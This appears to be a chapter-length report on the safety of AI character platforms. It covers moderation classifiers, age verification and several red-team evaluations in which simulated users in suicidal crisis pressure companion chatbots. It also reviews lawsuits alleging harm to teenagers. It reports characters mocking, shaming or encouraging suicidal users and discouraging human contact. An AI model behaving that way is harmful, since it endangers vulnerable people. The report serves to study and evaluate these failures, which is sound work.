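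A platform can screen chats without keeping a record of everything it finds. Software could score a message with a classifier, display a helpline if the score is high, and then discard the score, without anyone at the company reading the message. But the company then couldn't investigate complaints or measure how often the classifier was wrong. It could instead ask users who see the helpline whether it was helpful, and whether they would let the company keep that exchange for testing.

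Reading private chats is easier to defend for some harms than for others. If a user is trying to groom someone in a group chat, there is a victim who hasn't consented. But review may itself harm a woman writing a bleak story about her own grief if she stops writing honestly. AI Dungeon aims to offer a safe place where players can also explore their ideas "in a private way" (*How does content moderation work?*). Players' anger at its 2021 filter shows how quickly a platform can lose their trust by misjudging the balance between safety and privacy.

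### What an open classifier could do for a small project

The developer of a small frontend can try this approach without a safety team. Meta publishes Llama Guard, a family of open-weight models that label a message or reply as safe or unsafe and identify the category of harm, such as suicide and self-harm. The developer sends the model the latest exchange and decides what the program should do with the label.

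In its model card for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 (2024), Meta reports an F1 score of 0.939 on its own English test set. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of harmful texts that the model catches. The model wrongly flagged 4% of the safe texts.

These are good results, but most flags can still be false alarms because few messages in a chat are emergencies. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 messages come from a user in real danger, and the classifier catches 9. At a 4% false positive rate, it also flags about 400 of the other 9,990, so only about one flag in 45 is a real emergency. This is tolerable if a flag only displays a phone number in a corner of the screen, but not if it locks the account or alerts a moderator.

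Fiction would probably raise the error rate. Meta's test set wasn't made up of roleplay chats, and a villain's threat or a character's suicide note can look the same as the harmful text the model was trained to flag. A developer would have to measure this effect before relying on the classifier. A reasonable start would be a few hundred exchanges from consenting users, labeled by whether the danger was fictional or involved a real person.

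OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is more adaptable than Llama Guard because the developer writes the policy. Llama Guard comes with preset categories, though developers can alter them. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a roleplay frontend could write a policy that flags a message only when the user seems to be speaking about themselves, and include examples of messages that should and should not be flagged. The model reasons about the policy before it gives a verdict, which takes longer.

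OpenAI tested the model on several policies at once, counting a case as correct only if the verdict on every policy was right. The smaller version, with about 20 billion parameters, scored 43.6% and the larger one 46.3%. The test is strict, and OpenAI's much bigger GPT-5 scored about the same as the smaller version. Still, the results suggest that a developer should give the model one short policy instead of ten long ones. OpenAI advises that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can do better on complex risks.

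Checking messages with a classifier costs a website little. If a host charges 20 cents per million tokens and the frontend checks 1,000 tokens around each new message, a million checks cost $200. For people who run everything at home, memory is the bigger problem. Even when compressed, an 8-billion-parameter classifier takes up around 5 gigabytes, which is most of the memory on a 6-gigabyte graphics card that also has to run the roleplay model. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard needs about 16 gigabytes. A home user could run a smaller classifier on the main processor, with some delay and more errors, or check only every few messages.

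### How Character.AI restricted minors

A platform cannot learn who is typing from card rules or classifiers. For most of its history, Character.AI relied on the age users gave. *Character.AI*, a guide for families from Hwb, the Welsh government's education service, describes a sign-up form that asked for a date of birth but did not verify it.

On 29 October 2025, after several lawsuits over harm to children, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Fortune*). The change would affect about a tenth of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company cited questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". In citing them, it conceded that long, intimate conversations may themselves cause harm that filters for sex or violence would not prevent.

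During the transition, Character.AI first limited teenagers to two hours of chat a day, then lowered the limit in steps, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. Teenagers kept access to other features, such as Stories, in which the user makes choices in a guided plot. Stories still have characters, but they give a lonely teenager much less opportunity to form a relationship with one.

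Character.AI built its own age model and combined it with outside tools to find minors who had claimed to be adults. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that the model uses login details, activity on the platform and signals from other companies. Character.AI expected it to settle most cases without asking users for anything more. The rest go to Persona, an identity-checking company. Persona's *Verifying Age* lists several methods, including estimating age from a selfie and checking government ID. Persona keeps the ID for a week, and Character.AI never has direct access to it.

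PiunikaWeb reported that some adults complained at launch that the system had flagged them as minors and warned them that they would lose chat, but that they had no option in their settings to verify their age. The company explained on its help page that the feature was still rolling out and that people who couldn't see it didn't need to do anything yet. At launch the check covered only the United States, so elsewhere the new restriction presumably still depended on the date of birth users had entered.

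Such complaints are predictable even if a model is fairly accurate. Suppose Character.AI's model misclassified one adult in ten and one minor in ten, close to the overall rate in OpenAI's internal tests, and a tenth of the platform's 20 million users were under 18. The model would flag 1.8 million minors and miss 200,000, but it would also flag 1.8 million adults, half of everyone it flagged. The system therefore needs a quick, private way for users to appeal.

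Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child-safety advocates praised the age limit, while others questioned the planned age checks. The limit's future now depends on a new owner. Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that the buyer is committed to upholding the platform's safety standards.

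### Janitor AI's checks in three countries

JanitorAI has always been meant for adults, but it checks ages only where the law requires it. According to JanitorAI's *Age Verification for Australia, Brazil, and the UK*, checks began in Australia and Brazil on 24 April 2026 and in the UK on 15 June. Users there have to prove once, through the company k-ID, that they are over 18 before they can use the site.

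Users asked to verify their age on JanitorAI can choose between a short video selfie, a photo of a government ID, and AgeKey, which reuses a check they have already passed on a service such as Discord. JanitorAI says that software on the user's own device analyses the selfie, so nobody uploads or stores it, and that JanitorAI receives only a yes or no. On Meta's services, by contrast, a face scan involves uploading a photo to servers run by another company, Yoti, according to the digital rights group EFF.

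Janitor AI considered blocking these countries entirely but decided against it to keep the service available. Verification is clearly better for adults than a block, but the two measures have much the same weakness with teenagers, because both depend on the site working out where the user is. Janitor AI does this by IP address alone, so it won't ask for proof of age from a user in Manchester whose connection appears to come from another country.

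JanitorAI has no plans to extend its age checks, so a sixteen-year-old in the United States who lost open-ended chat on Character.AI could move to a site that has far more sexual content and doesn't require proof of age. JanitorAI bans users it reasonably suspects of being minors, but a teenager who doesn't mention school may go undetected. Age checks on one large platform could make things worse for teenagers who move to another, although those who give up character chat altogether may benefit.

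### How accurate is a face scan?

A selfie check estimates age from a face, and its errors matter most for users close to 18. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of six age-estimation programs. On a large set of visa photos, the best had a mean absolute error (the average gap between estimated and true age) of 3.1 years, compared with 4.3 years for the best program in 2014. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's.

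If age estimates have an average error of 3.1 years and follow a bell curve centred on the true age, the standard deviation of the errors is 3.1 × √(π/2), or about 3.9 years. A site can use this rough figure to choose the estimated age at which it lets people in without further proof.

| Estimated age needed to pass | 16-year-olds who pass | 20-year-olds who fail | 30-year-olds who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
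| 18 | 30% | 30% | 0.1% |
| 21 | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| 25 | 1% | 90% | 10% |

With an estimated-age limit of 18, nearly a third of sixteen-year-olds would get in. Raising the limit to 25 would keep almost all of them out, but nine in ten twenty-year-olds would then need another check, such as an ID scan, which many would rather avoid on a site for erotic roleplay. The real figures depend on the program, the camera and the light. Newer programs may be more accurate, but the trade-off remains as long as some sixteen-year-olds look twenty.

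A face scan also checks only the age of whoever holds the phone at that moment, so a child's older brother can pass the scan and hand the phone back.

### What local frontends offer instead

SillyTavern's developers can't check anyone's age or messages, but the program has access controls. The owner of a copy can require a password, limit which devices may connect, and set up separate accounts. These controls keep strangers and relatives from reading a user's stories. A parent could also use them to keep a child out of the program, but they don't limit what a character may write once the child has access.

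Community rules provide a small part of the missing screening. Moderators of a project's Discord server or subreddit can remove character cards and ban people who post illegal material, but they have authority only over what people post there. Discord and Reddit also restrict adult content to areas marked for adults.

Developers have principled reasons for letting users decide what content to allow. SillyTavern's developers want to give people as much control over their prompts as possible, and a compulsory filter would reduce that control. The founder of Chub AI, who goes by Lore, told Fortune that he started his card-sharing site because Character.AI wouldn't "allow certain things". Many users share his frustration, and private stories that no one else reads are among the writing least likely to harm others.

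There is also a practical reason. Because the code is open, a volunteer might spend months on a safeguard that the users it mainly targets could remove in an afternoon, while everyone else puts up with its false alarms.

But other users would leave a safeguard on. Someone who isn't thinking about suicide when they install a chat program has no reason to look for a crisis setting, and may be in no state to look for one later. A helpline message that is on by default and easy to turn off would leave adults in control of their stories. It could run entirely on the user's computer and send nothing to anyone.

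The argument that users control their own setup is also weaker for a child on a family computer, who may not have chosen the model, the card or the settings. A locked profile for younger users, with a fixed prompt and no imported cards, would give parents a better option than allowing the whole program or blocking it, though it wouldn't stop a determined teenager with access to the files. Maintaining the profile, along with a list of helplines for a hundred countries that soon goes out of date, would be a lot to ask of unpaid volunteers.

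## What safety tests of character platforms have found

In February 2026, Wei and colleagues presented the first large-scale safety test of character platforms at NDSS, a computer security conference. They put harmful questions to characters on 16 platforms and found 65.1% of the answers unsafe. Ten ordinary language models tested without a character gave unsafe answers 17.7% of the time. Other researchers have since tested longer conversations, including some with simulated users in a suicidal crisis.

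### Sixteen platforms and 5,000 questions

The researchers picked 200 characters on each platform, the 100 most popular and 100 others at random from the default listing. They took 5,000 questions from SALAD-Bench, a public collection that covers 16 categories of harm, such as toxic content, fraud and dangerous information. They shuffled the questions into 100 lists of 50 and gave each popular character one list, then reshuffled them for the other 100 characters, so the characters on each platform answered the full set twice. They asked each question in a new chat. A language model called MD-Judge rated the answers from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as unsafe.

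Joyland had the highest share of unsafe answers, at 80%, and LoveScape the lowest, at just under 39%. Character.AI had the third-lowest share, and Janitor AI was near the middle. All ten ordinary models had lower shares than any of the platforms, at 25% or less.

Platforms did worst on security threats, manipulation and illegal activities, where the median platform gave unsafe answers to about 80% of the questions. The gap with ordinary models was especially wide for unfair portrayals of people and for false beliefs, where the median platform failed about 60% of the time and ordinary models almost never did.

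Adult content did not count as unsafe when it came from characters designed to produce it. Characters not meant to be sexual still failed an average of 46% of the adult-content questions, so a user who hides adult characters from the listing can't rely on the rest to avoid such content.

Popular characters scored worse than the others on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. If popularity made no difference, popular characters would score worse on 13 or more platforms only about 1% of the time. The likely reason is that users like the domineering characters that Kieserman and colleagues describe. Wei and colleagues point out that this gives platforms a commercial reason not to tighten their rules.

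### Do characters on the same platform really differ?

Two characters can get different scores by luck, because each answered only 50 questions. Suppose every character on a platform had the same 65% chance of giving an unsafe answer. Their scores would follow a binomial distribution, the pattern that repeated flips of a weighted coin produce, with a standard deviation of

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 50) ≈ 0.067,

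or 6.7 percentage points. About 95 in 100 of these identical characters would score between 52% and 78%. A character with 60% and another with 70% might therefore be equally safe.

To test whether characters differ, the researchers compared each platform's spread of scores with the binomial pattern, using a chi-square test to check whether the mismatch was too large to be due to chance. It was on all 16 platforms (p < 0.001). They also divided each ordinary model's answers into 100 lists of 50, as if 100 identical characters had given them, and the lists' scores followed the binomial pattern. This makes it unlikely that some characters did badly only because they got harder questions.

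The test shows that characters differ, but not by how much. The researchers got a better idea of the size of the differences by having a language model label each character's traits, then comparing each character's score with the average for its platform.

| Trait | Average difference from the platform's score |
|---|---|
| Villain, criminal or sex worker | More than +15 points |
| Cruel, vain or corrupt | About +13 |
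| The user's enemy | +8 |
| Dislikes the user | +5 |
| Likes the user | −2 |
| The user's friend | −4 |
| Humble, optimistic or diplomatic | About −10 |

So a cruel character and a humble one on the same platform would differ by about 23 points on average. These are correlations, and character authors tend to combine traits, so the figures don't show the effect of changing a single word on a character card.

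Wei and colleagues then trained a classifier to pick out less safe characters from their traits, popularity and adult-content setting. It achieved an F1 score of 0.81. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If precision and recall were equal, the classifier would catch about four in five of the less safe characters, and about one flag in five would be wrong. A platform should expect worse results because the researchers left out the hardest cases. They counted a character as less safe if its score was at least one standard deviation above the mean, and as safer if it was below the mean. They excluded everyone in between, which is about a third of characters if the scores follow a bell curve. A platform would have to classify those too. However, it could use the full text of each card, which the researchers usually couldn't see.

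### How far to trust the 65%

The researchers used SALAD-Bench's deliberately difficult "attack enhanced" questions because these expose more problems, so the 65% doesn't mean that two in three replies in an ordinary chat are unsafe. But the ordinary models answered the same questions, so difficulty alone can't explain the gap.

Asking each question twice may also have raised the figure. The researchers did this because some platforms cut replies short and some characters begin with a fixed line, and they judged the two answers as one. A character therefore had two chances to fail. If the answers were independent and each was unsafe with probability *q*, then

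1 − (1 − *q*)² = 0.651, so *q* ≈ 0.41.

The rate for a single answer could thus be as low as 41%. It is probably higher, since a character that answers a harmful question once is likely to do so again. The paper says the ordinary models were tested the same way but doesn't state whether they also got two attempts. If they got only one, a second could have raised their rate from 17.7% to about 32%, still half the platforms' rate.

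MD-Judge's mistakes matter less because its false alarms and misses nearly cancelled out. On 500 answers that the researchers labelled by hand, it agreed with them on 85% and flagged only about 4% more answers than they did.

Villains are a more serious problem for the test. A vampire who insults the user is behaving as its creator intended, but the judge may still mark the reply as toxic. This can explain part of the score for toxic content. Playing a villain is a weaker excuse for giving usable advice on fraud, because the advice works just as well outside the story.

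The test also covered only default settings. On Janitor AI the default model is presumably JanitorLLM, so the result doesn't apply to users who connect Claude or DeepSeek. The comparison models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all date from 2025 or earlier. Developers have since released safer models and platforms may have changed theirs, so the gap may now be wider or narrower.

The evidence still supports three of the study's conclusions: the platforms were much less safe than ordinary models on the same questions, characters on one platform differed in safety, and limits on adult content often failed. The exact percentages and the ranking of platforms are less likely to match what a user would experience today.

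The study also doesn't show what causes the 47-point gap between platforms and ordinary models. The ordinary models had no character card, so the gap combines the effects of the card, the platform's hidden instructions and the model, which may be a roleplay fine-tune with weakened refusals. Differences between characters on the same platform are easier to interpret, because they must come from the cards if all the characters run on one model. Comparing Joyland with LoveScape doesn't isolate the model's effect, because the researchers tested different characters on each.

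### Simulated users in a suicidal crisis

None of SALAD-Bench's 16 categories is specifically for suicide and self-harm. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots on these topics directly in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. Most of them work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and one works for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation.

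In one test, a language model played six people, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow, in 960 chats of 20 turns each with the public versions of eight chatbots: three Character.AI characters, the companion app Replika and four general assistants. The people had thoughts of suicide in half the chats and a suicide plan in the other half. GPT-5.4 checked every reply for nine harmful behaviours, or "red flags", such as endorsing hopeless beliefs, shaming the user or discouraging human contact. One reply could receive several flags.

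| Chatbot | Chats with at least five red flags | Red flags per chat |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% | 15 |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% | 17 |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% | 16 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 12 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1 |

The companion apps also rarely gave crisis referrals of any kind. They did so in 5.4% of chats about suicidal thoughts and 17.9% of chats about a suicide plan, compared with 82.9% and 96.7% for the general assistants.

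Chatbots that recognised the danger didn't always respond well. Grok fully recognised it in 85% of chats but did almost as badly as the Character.AI characters. In one chat, Character.AI's Therapist identified the risk and then mocked a man who said he was tired of being a burden. Replika's failures could sound kind, as when it wished the simulated widow a peaceful night after she announced that she was about to carry out her plan.

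In another chat, Character.AI's content filter did not interrupt until turn 18, although the user had been describing a plan for most of the conversation. The character then went on as before. A filter that looks for a particular kind of sentence may react too late to danger that was already clear from the conversation as a whole.

The counts give the same weight to a reply in which the assistant offers itself as a substitute for friends and to one that encourages a suicide plan. This helps explain why Claude and GPT-5.5 had at least one red flag in nearly half their chats although they mostly did well. Six outside experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours, but the team reports no comparison between GPT-5.4's labels and human ones. GPT-5.4 also comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, one of the assistants whose chats it labelled. These weaknesses could not plausibly account for the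 difference between 10% and 85%, but they make the order of the two safest assistants uncertain.

The simulated people spoke in ways typical of Singapore, including Singlish, which some models may handle less well. Two were teenagers. Character.AI no longer allows teenagers to have open-ended chats, so those results apply to a teenager who gets past the age check.

Juneja and Lomidze (*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, 2026) found similar weaknesses in characters without an obviously harmful role. They simulated nine at-risk users on Replika, then repeated the test with two widely used Character.AI characters, a boyfriend and a girlfriend, chosen for being neutral. Character.AI's replies were mostly neutral or caring, but the harmful ones were concentrated after the user's most alarming messages. In the type of reply where harm was most common,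 60.3% of responses to a stated risky intention were harmful.

### Separating the model from the card

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on the same character cards, as a fair comparison requires. The test used 1,300 combinations of a user, a matching companion character and a situation, covering 13 kinds of harm, including self-harm, manipulation and controlling behaviour. Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, with instructions to push the character towards a particular failure. The model under test received the card and the conversation but not the purpose of the test. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results, and its judgements closely matched those of human annotators.

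The table shows the share of chats in which the character did what the simulated user was pushing for.

| Model | One turn | Seven turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 2.7% | 9.9% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.6% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9.0% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9% | 49.8% |
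| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 23.2% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 57.9% |
| **Average** | **9.8%** | **28.1%** |

With the same character cards, failure rates differed roughly tenfold between models. This matters most to people who bring their own API key. The developers of DeepSeek, GLM and MiMo supply most of the models that SillyTavern's users choose on OpenRouter. In this test, DeepSeek-V3.2 failed about four times as often as GLM and MiMo in seven-turn chats. Being open-weight didn't make a model unsafe, since GLM and MiMo did far better than the closed GPT-4o mini.

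Qwen3-32B did worst in this test but was the third safest of the ten ordinary models in the test by Wei and colleagues. The two tests used different questions and compared different models, and only one gave the model a character to play. A good safety score as an assistant is therefore weak evidence that a model will be safe as a companion.

A single-question test can also miss most of the failures that occur in longer chats. Of the seven-turn chats that went wrong, only 16% did so at the first reply. The timing of the failures suggests that models do not become steadily less careful as a conversation goes on. The following estimates combine the overall failure rate with the study's figures on when failures began.

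| Turn | Chats that first went wrong at that turn |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% |
| 2 and 3 | 5.6% each |
| 4 and 5 | 3.9% each |
| 6 and 7 | 2.2% each |

The risk per turn was highest early and then fell by more than half. Longer chats failed more often because they gave the model more chances to fail. A character that had resisted pressure for five turns usually kept resisting. Seven turns is still short for roleplay, and a real user may let a story drift slowly instead of applying pressure.

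Measuring the card's effect requires keeping the model the same and changing the character. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues tested seven models with eight fictional characters and with none. The characters included Gaston, the vampire Lestat and HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. At the start of a conversation, a model playing a character was more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same model without one. It also refused more harmless requests. Over more than 100 exchanges, its refusal rate for harmful requests rose towards that of the model without a character.

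Along with this improvement, the models gradually lost the character's style, knowledge and personality, which roleplayers would notice. The study's longest conversations ran to 60,000 tokens or more, but SillyTavern may send the model only the latest 8,192 and can repeat instructions from the character card at the end. A real frontend could therefore preserve the character, and the higher risk that comes with it, for longer.

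The three Character.AI characters in the crisis test can be compared on a smaller scale because they all ran on the platform's default model. Their overall results ranged from 85.0% to 92.5%, a gap that chance could explain with 120 chats each. The type of harm differed much more. In chats about suicidal thoughts, the Bully shamed the user 4.6 times on average, while the Best Friend almost never did. When the user had a plan, the Best Friend endorsed harmful beliefs about twice as often as the Bully and had slightly more red flags overall, so a platform that reviewed only menacing characters would have missed these harms. The comparison doesn't show how much of the harm the cards caused, because the Singapore team could not test Character.AI's model without a card.

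Nobody appears to have published a test that runs the same model and character card through different frontends. Such a test would be fairly inexpensive. Researchers could connect one model to SillyTavern, Janitor AI and a plain API request, using the same card and simulated users and keeping each frontend's default settings. The results would show whether a one-sentence main prompt, a short context window or the order of instructions changes how a model responds to someone in distress. Without such a test, claims that one frontend is safer than another rest on the frontends' features rather than measured behaviour.

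### Two weeks of roleplay with real users

Real users, unlike simulated ones, can report whether a chat made them feel better. For *Beyond Her* (2026), Deng, Xie and colleagues interviewed 16 people who used roleplay companions, then followed 102 adults in Australia for 14 days. Participants chatted for about ten minutes a day during the first week and not at all during the second. Because the researchers couldn't record chats on Character.AI, they built their own platform, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and recreated 500 popular Character.AI characters.

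The researchers divided participants into four groups by their initial levels of depression, loneliness and social anxiety. Fifty-seven were low on all three, 23 were high on all three, 12 mainly had social anxiety and 10 had milder distress. Participants reported their mood with emoji several times a day and filled in a standard depression questionnaire at the start, after one week and after two weeks.

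Mood tended to rise during each day's chats in all four groups, though the increase in the anxious group could have been due to chance. Depression scores fell over the first week in the two most distressed groups. But the study had no comparison group that didn't chat. People who score unusually high on a questionnaire often score lower the next time anyway, so the characters may not have caused the improvement.

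Deng and colleagues also report that depression rose again in the mildly distressed group once the chats stopped, and treat this as a warning about delayed harm. The evidence is thin because the group had only ten people and the reported statistics are inconsistent. The paper gives *Z* = 1.05 and p = 0.040, but that *Z* corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.29, which would not be significant. The anxious group's mood declined between the first and sixth days, but that group had only 12 people, and this was one of several time spans the researchers tested.

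The type of character also mattered, at least in the short term. In every group, mood improved with mentors and supportive friends. With romantic companions, it fell slightly among people high on all three measures, but the drop was not statistically significant. Participants chose their own characters, so people who already felt worse may have preferred romantic companions.

In contrast with the 65% from Wei and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation classifier and two of the researchers flagged about 17% of the 17,305 exchanges in the chats themselves. More than half of the flagged exchanges involved violence and most of the rest harassment, while only 70, or 0.4% of the total, concerned self-harm. The group with the fewest psychological difficulties had the highest share of flagged exchanges, at 24%, compared with 6% to 11% in the others. The number of flags was therefore a poor guide to who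 was vulnerable, and a platform that relied on it would mostly find people enjoying fight scenes rather than people in need of help.

The study excluded people with serious mental-health conditions, which was ethically sensible but means it can't show how they would have fared. Ten minutes a day is also much less than the two hours Character.AI users reportedly average.

### Common Sense Media's rating for families

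Common Sense Media rated Character.AI an "unacceptable" risk for children and teenagers and recommended that nobody under 18 use it. Its testers chatted with characters and assessed the product against the organisation's eight principles for AI. They repeatedly got dangerous advice and content that promoted violence. Some found that switching to voice mode removed the protections for teenagers and allowed explicit sexual roleplay. The academic tests used only text, so they could not have found this problem.

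The rating dates from when Character.AI still admitted teenagers and relied on the age they entered. The company has since ended open-ended chat for minors, which is close to what the testers wanted. The assessment describes its testing only in general terms and doesn't give the number of chats or the share that went wrong. It is good evidence that these failures could happen, but not of how common they were or whether the platform has improved.

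The recommendation rests on a judgment about teenagers as well as on the test results. Common Sense Media acknowledges that characters can encourage creative writing or give a teenager somewhere to discuss a difficult subject, but concludes that the possible harm outweighs these benefits at an age when people are still learning about relationships. Someone could accept every test result and still disagree that this is true for a seventeen-year-old who writes fantasy adventures.

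### What counts as unsafe in a story

All these tests require judgments about when a fictional reply is harmful, and some of those judgments look odd. In *Beyond Her*, the flagged harassment includes an exchange in which a participant and the superhero Miles Morales complain about rich people as "fat cats". A flagged exchange about self-harm is more ambiguous. A participant asked Walter White, the drug maker from the series *Breaking Bad*, whether he would rather die or go to prison, and he chose death. As an answer to a fan's question, this is faithful to the character. But the participant belonged to the group with high depression, loneliness and anxiety, and it is unclear from the text alone whether the question was only about the character.

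*CompanionSafe* includes control and infidelity among its harm categories. A companion that tries to isolate a lonely user is a real concern, but a possessive mafia boss, a role many Character.AI users request, would fail the same test just for staying in character. The study reduced this problem by designing supportive companions to suit each simulated user, but its scores may be of little use for judging darker fiction.

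In their conference slides, Wei and colleagues use Asuka, a sharp-tongued anime heroine, to illustrate the conflict between staying in character and responding safely. In their example, a user tells Asuka that they feel suicidal. A standard refusal breaks character, and a blocked message leaves the user confused. An unrestricted model might reply with a cruel insult, which suits Asuka but could be dangerous. The researchers suggest that platforms label each character's risks and let users choose the level of risk they want.

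Labels would help people avoid abusive characters, but they are less suited to a crisis, because someone who chose a harsh character for fun may be in a different state months later. The slides also leave out the possibility that Asuka could stay recognisably herself while taking the user seriously. Models can stay in character when setting other limits. In *Beyond Her*, characters often turned down explicit sexual requests with a joke in their own voice, although some participants' mood dropped afterwards.

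A better test would use pairs of conversations. In one, a sailor in the story says he wants to die. In the other, the scene is the same, but the user adds that she means herself. A good model would continue the story in the first conversation and respond to the user herself in the second. Researchers could then count how often a model interrupts harmless fiction and how often it misses a real disclosure. A model that refused every dark scene would score badly on this test, as would one that never left the story.

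## Harm linked to conversations with characters

Unlike evidence about simulated users, evidence about real people who came to harm comes mostly from lawsuits, state investigations and journalists, and much of it is allegation. The suits against Character.AI have led to settlements but no verdict, so no court has decided whether a character's words caused anyone's death.

### Suicide and self-harm

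Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of long, intimate conversations with characters on Character.AI. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reports that he died minutes after exchanging messages with a character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024, in what Harrison Dupré calls a first-of-its-kind case. Google licensed Character.AI's technology in 2024 and rehired the founders. Garcia alleged that the conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse, and that the platform caused her son's breakdown and death.

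A 2025 ruling allowed Garcia's product-liability claims to proceed. Character.AI and Google settled with her in January 2026, before the case reached trial, according to Horwitz (2026) in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*.

Two families in Texas also sued the company, accusing it of psychologically abusing children aged 11 and 17. According to their suit, a character told one child to self-harm and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports several suits by families who say their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform.

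Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued the company and its founders on 8 January 2026. This was the first state action against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. He alleges that a human-like design and weak safeguards exposed minors to harm, in breach of consumer-protection and privacy laws. Coleman redacted many details of the complaint at first, then filed an unredacted version in October.

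The unredacted complaint describes chats that Kentucky says took place in 2025. In one, a character insulted a user's looks and advised them to starve themselves. In another, a character encouraged someone who was considering self-harm. The complaint also cites a March 2025 email in which a user told the company's help centre that a character had mocked their mental illness and urged them to kill themselves. Unlike a chat transcript alone, the email, if genuine, is evidence that the company had received a warning.

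Horwitz cautions that it is unclear how the chats came about, and the filing doesn't give everyone's age. An investigator may have steered a character towards a bad reply, in which case the transcript would show that the product could produce such a reply, but not that a vulnerable child had received it.

Character.AI did not immediately comment on the unredacted filing, though it has said it prioritises users' safety. A Google spokesman said Google played no part in developing Character.AI's products. When Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in 2025, it called the changes "extraordinary steps" and in many respects "more conservative than our peers" (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). In 2026 it announced further measures, including stronger monitoring of conversations and better access to mental health resources for users who express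 suicidal thoughts.

Some characters are designed to encourage self-harm. Graphika's *Character Flaws*, a March 2025 study by a company that analyses online networks, describes characters that people with eating disorders had built and shared as "coaches" or companions. Several on Character.AI had thousands of chats, and one had more than 15,000. Their creators mostly discussed them on X and Tumblr, in communities that existed long before language models.

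Responsibility is harder to assign because the people most at risk sometimes wrote the character card themselves. Graphika's analysts also found it easy to get similar language from general-purpose chatbots, so removing the characters would not have eliminated the danger, but it would have stopped a platform from offering them to anyone who searched.

### What the cases can show about cause

A chat log can establish what a character wrote and when, but a claim that the chat caused harm also depends on what the user would have done without it, which the log can't show.

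The number of users who die by suicide is by itself a poor guide to whether a platform causes harm, because a large platform will have such deaths even if it causes none. Character.AI's records listed more than 2.1 million US accounts with a declared age under 18. If each belonged to a different teenager, and 6 in every 100,000 teenagers died by suicide each year, about 126 account holders would die by suicide in a year even if the chats had no effect.

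Now suppose that using the platform multiplied the risk by *r*. The share of users' deaths that would not have happened otherwise is

(*r* − 1) / *r*.

If *r* were 1.2, there would be about 25 additional deaths a year. For any one of the roughly 151 deaths, the chance that it would not have happened without the platform would be about one in six, unless more was known about the case. That chance exceeds one half only if *r* is greater than 2. None of the studies described so far measured *r*, and it could be below 1 for some users if talking to a character helps them when they are distressed.

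Lonely and depressed teenagers may seek out characters because they are already unwell, which would produce a link between use and suicide even if use had no effect. In an individual case, more is usually known than the fact of use. A message urging a boy to die, sent minutes before his suicide, is much stronger evidence that the chats contributed than a harmless conversation the previous week. Months of messages may also show whether his despair began before or after the heavy use.

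In the Singapore team's tests, Character.AI's characters often responded harmfully to simulated users in a suicidal crisis, which makes the allegations more plausible. The tests measured only the characters' replies, not their effects on people. There is strong evidence that the platform exposed distressed people to dangerous messages. The evidence that those messages contributed to some deaths is weaker, and it is not enough to estimate how many.

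A platform can act without an estimate of *r*. No user benefits from a character that encourages suicide outside the story, so preventing this is justified even if such messages rarely change what people do.

### Sexualised child characters

Graphika counted characters that sexualized minors. Its analysts searched five platforms by keyword for characters active on 31 January 2025. They also collected the 20,000 posts with the most engagement from each of eight Reddit communities and read archived 4chan discussions and public Discord servers.

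A study of Chub AI, Character.AI, Janitor AI, SpicyChat and CrushOn.AI found more than 10,000 characters labelled as sexualised minors or as part of such a roleplay. Nearly all were on Chub AI, including 7,140 labelled as sexualised girls and around 4,000 labelled as underage characters in abuse scenarios. The study found just over 100 on the other four platforms.

The analysts did not chat with these characters, so the figures measure what creators published, not what models wrote or how many people took part. The two Chub AI counts may also overlap if some cards had both labels. A keyword search finds more of this material on a site where creators label it openly than on a site that bans it, where they have a reason to disguise it. The real gap between Chub AI and the others is therefore probably smaller than the gap in the counts, though it would take a great deal of hidden material to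 close it.

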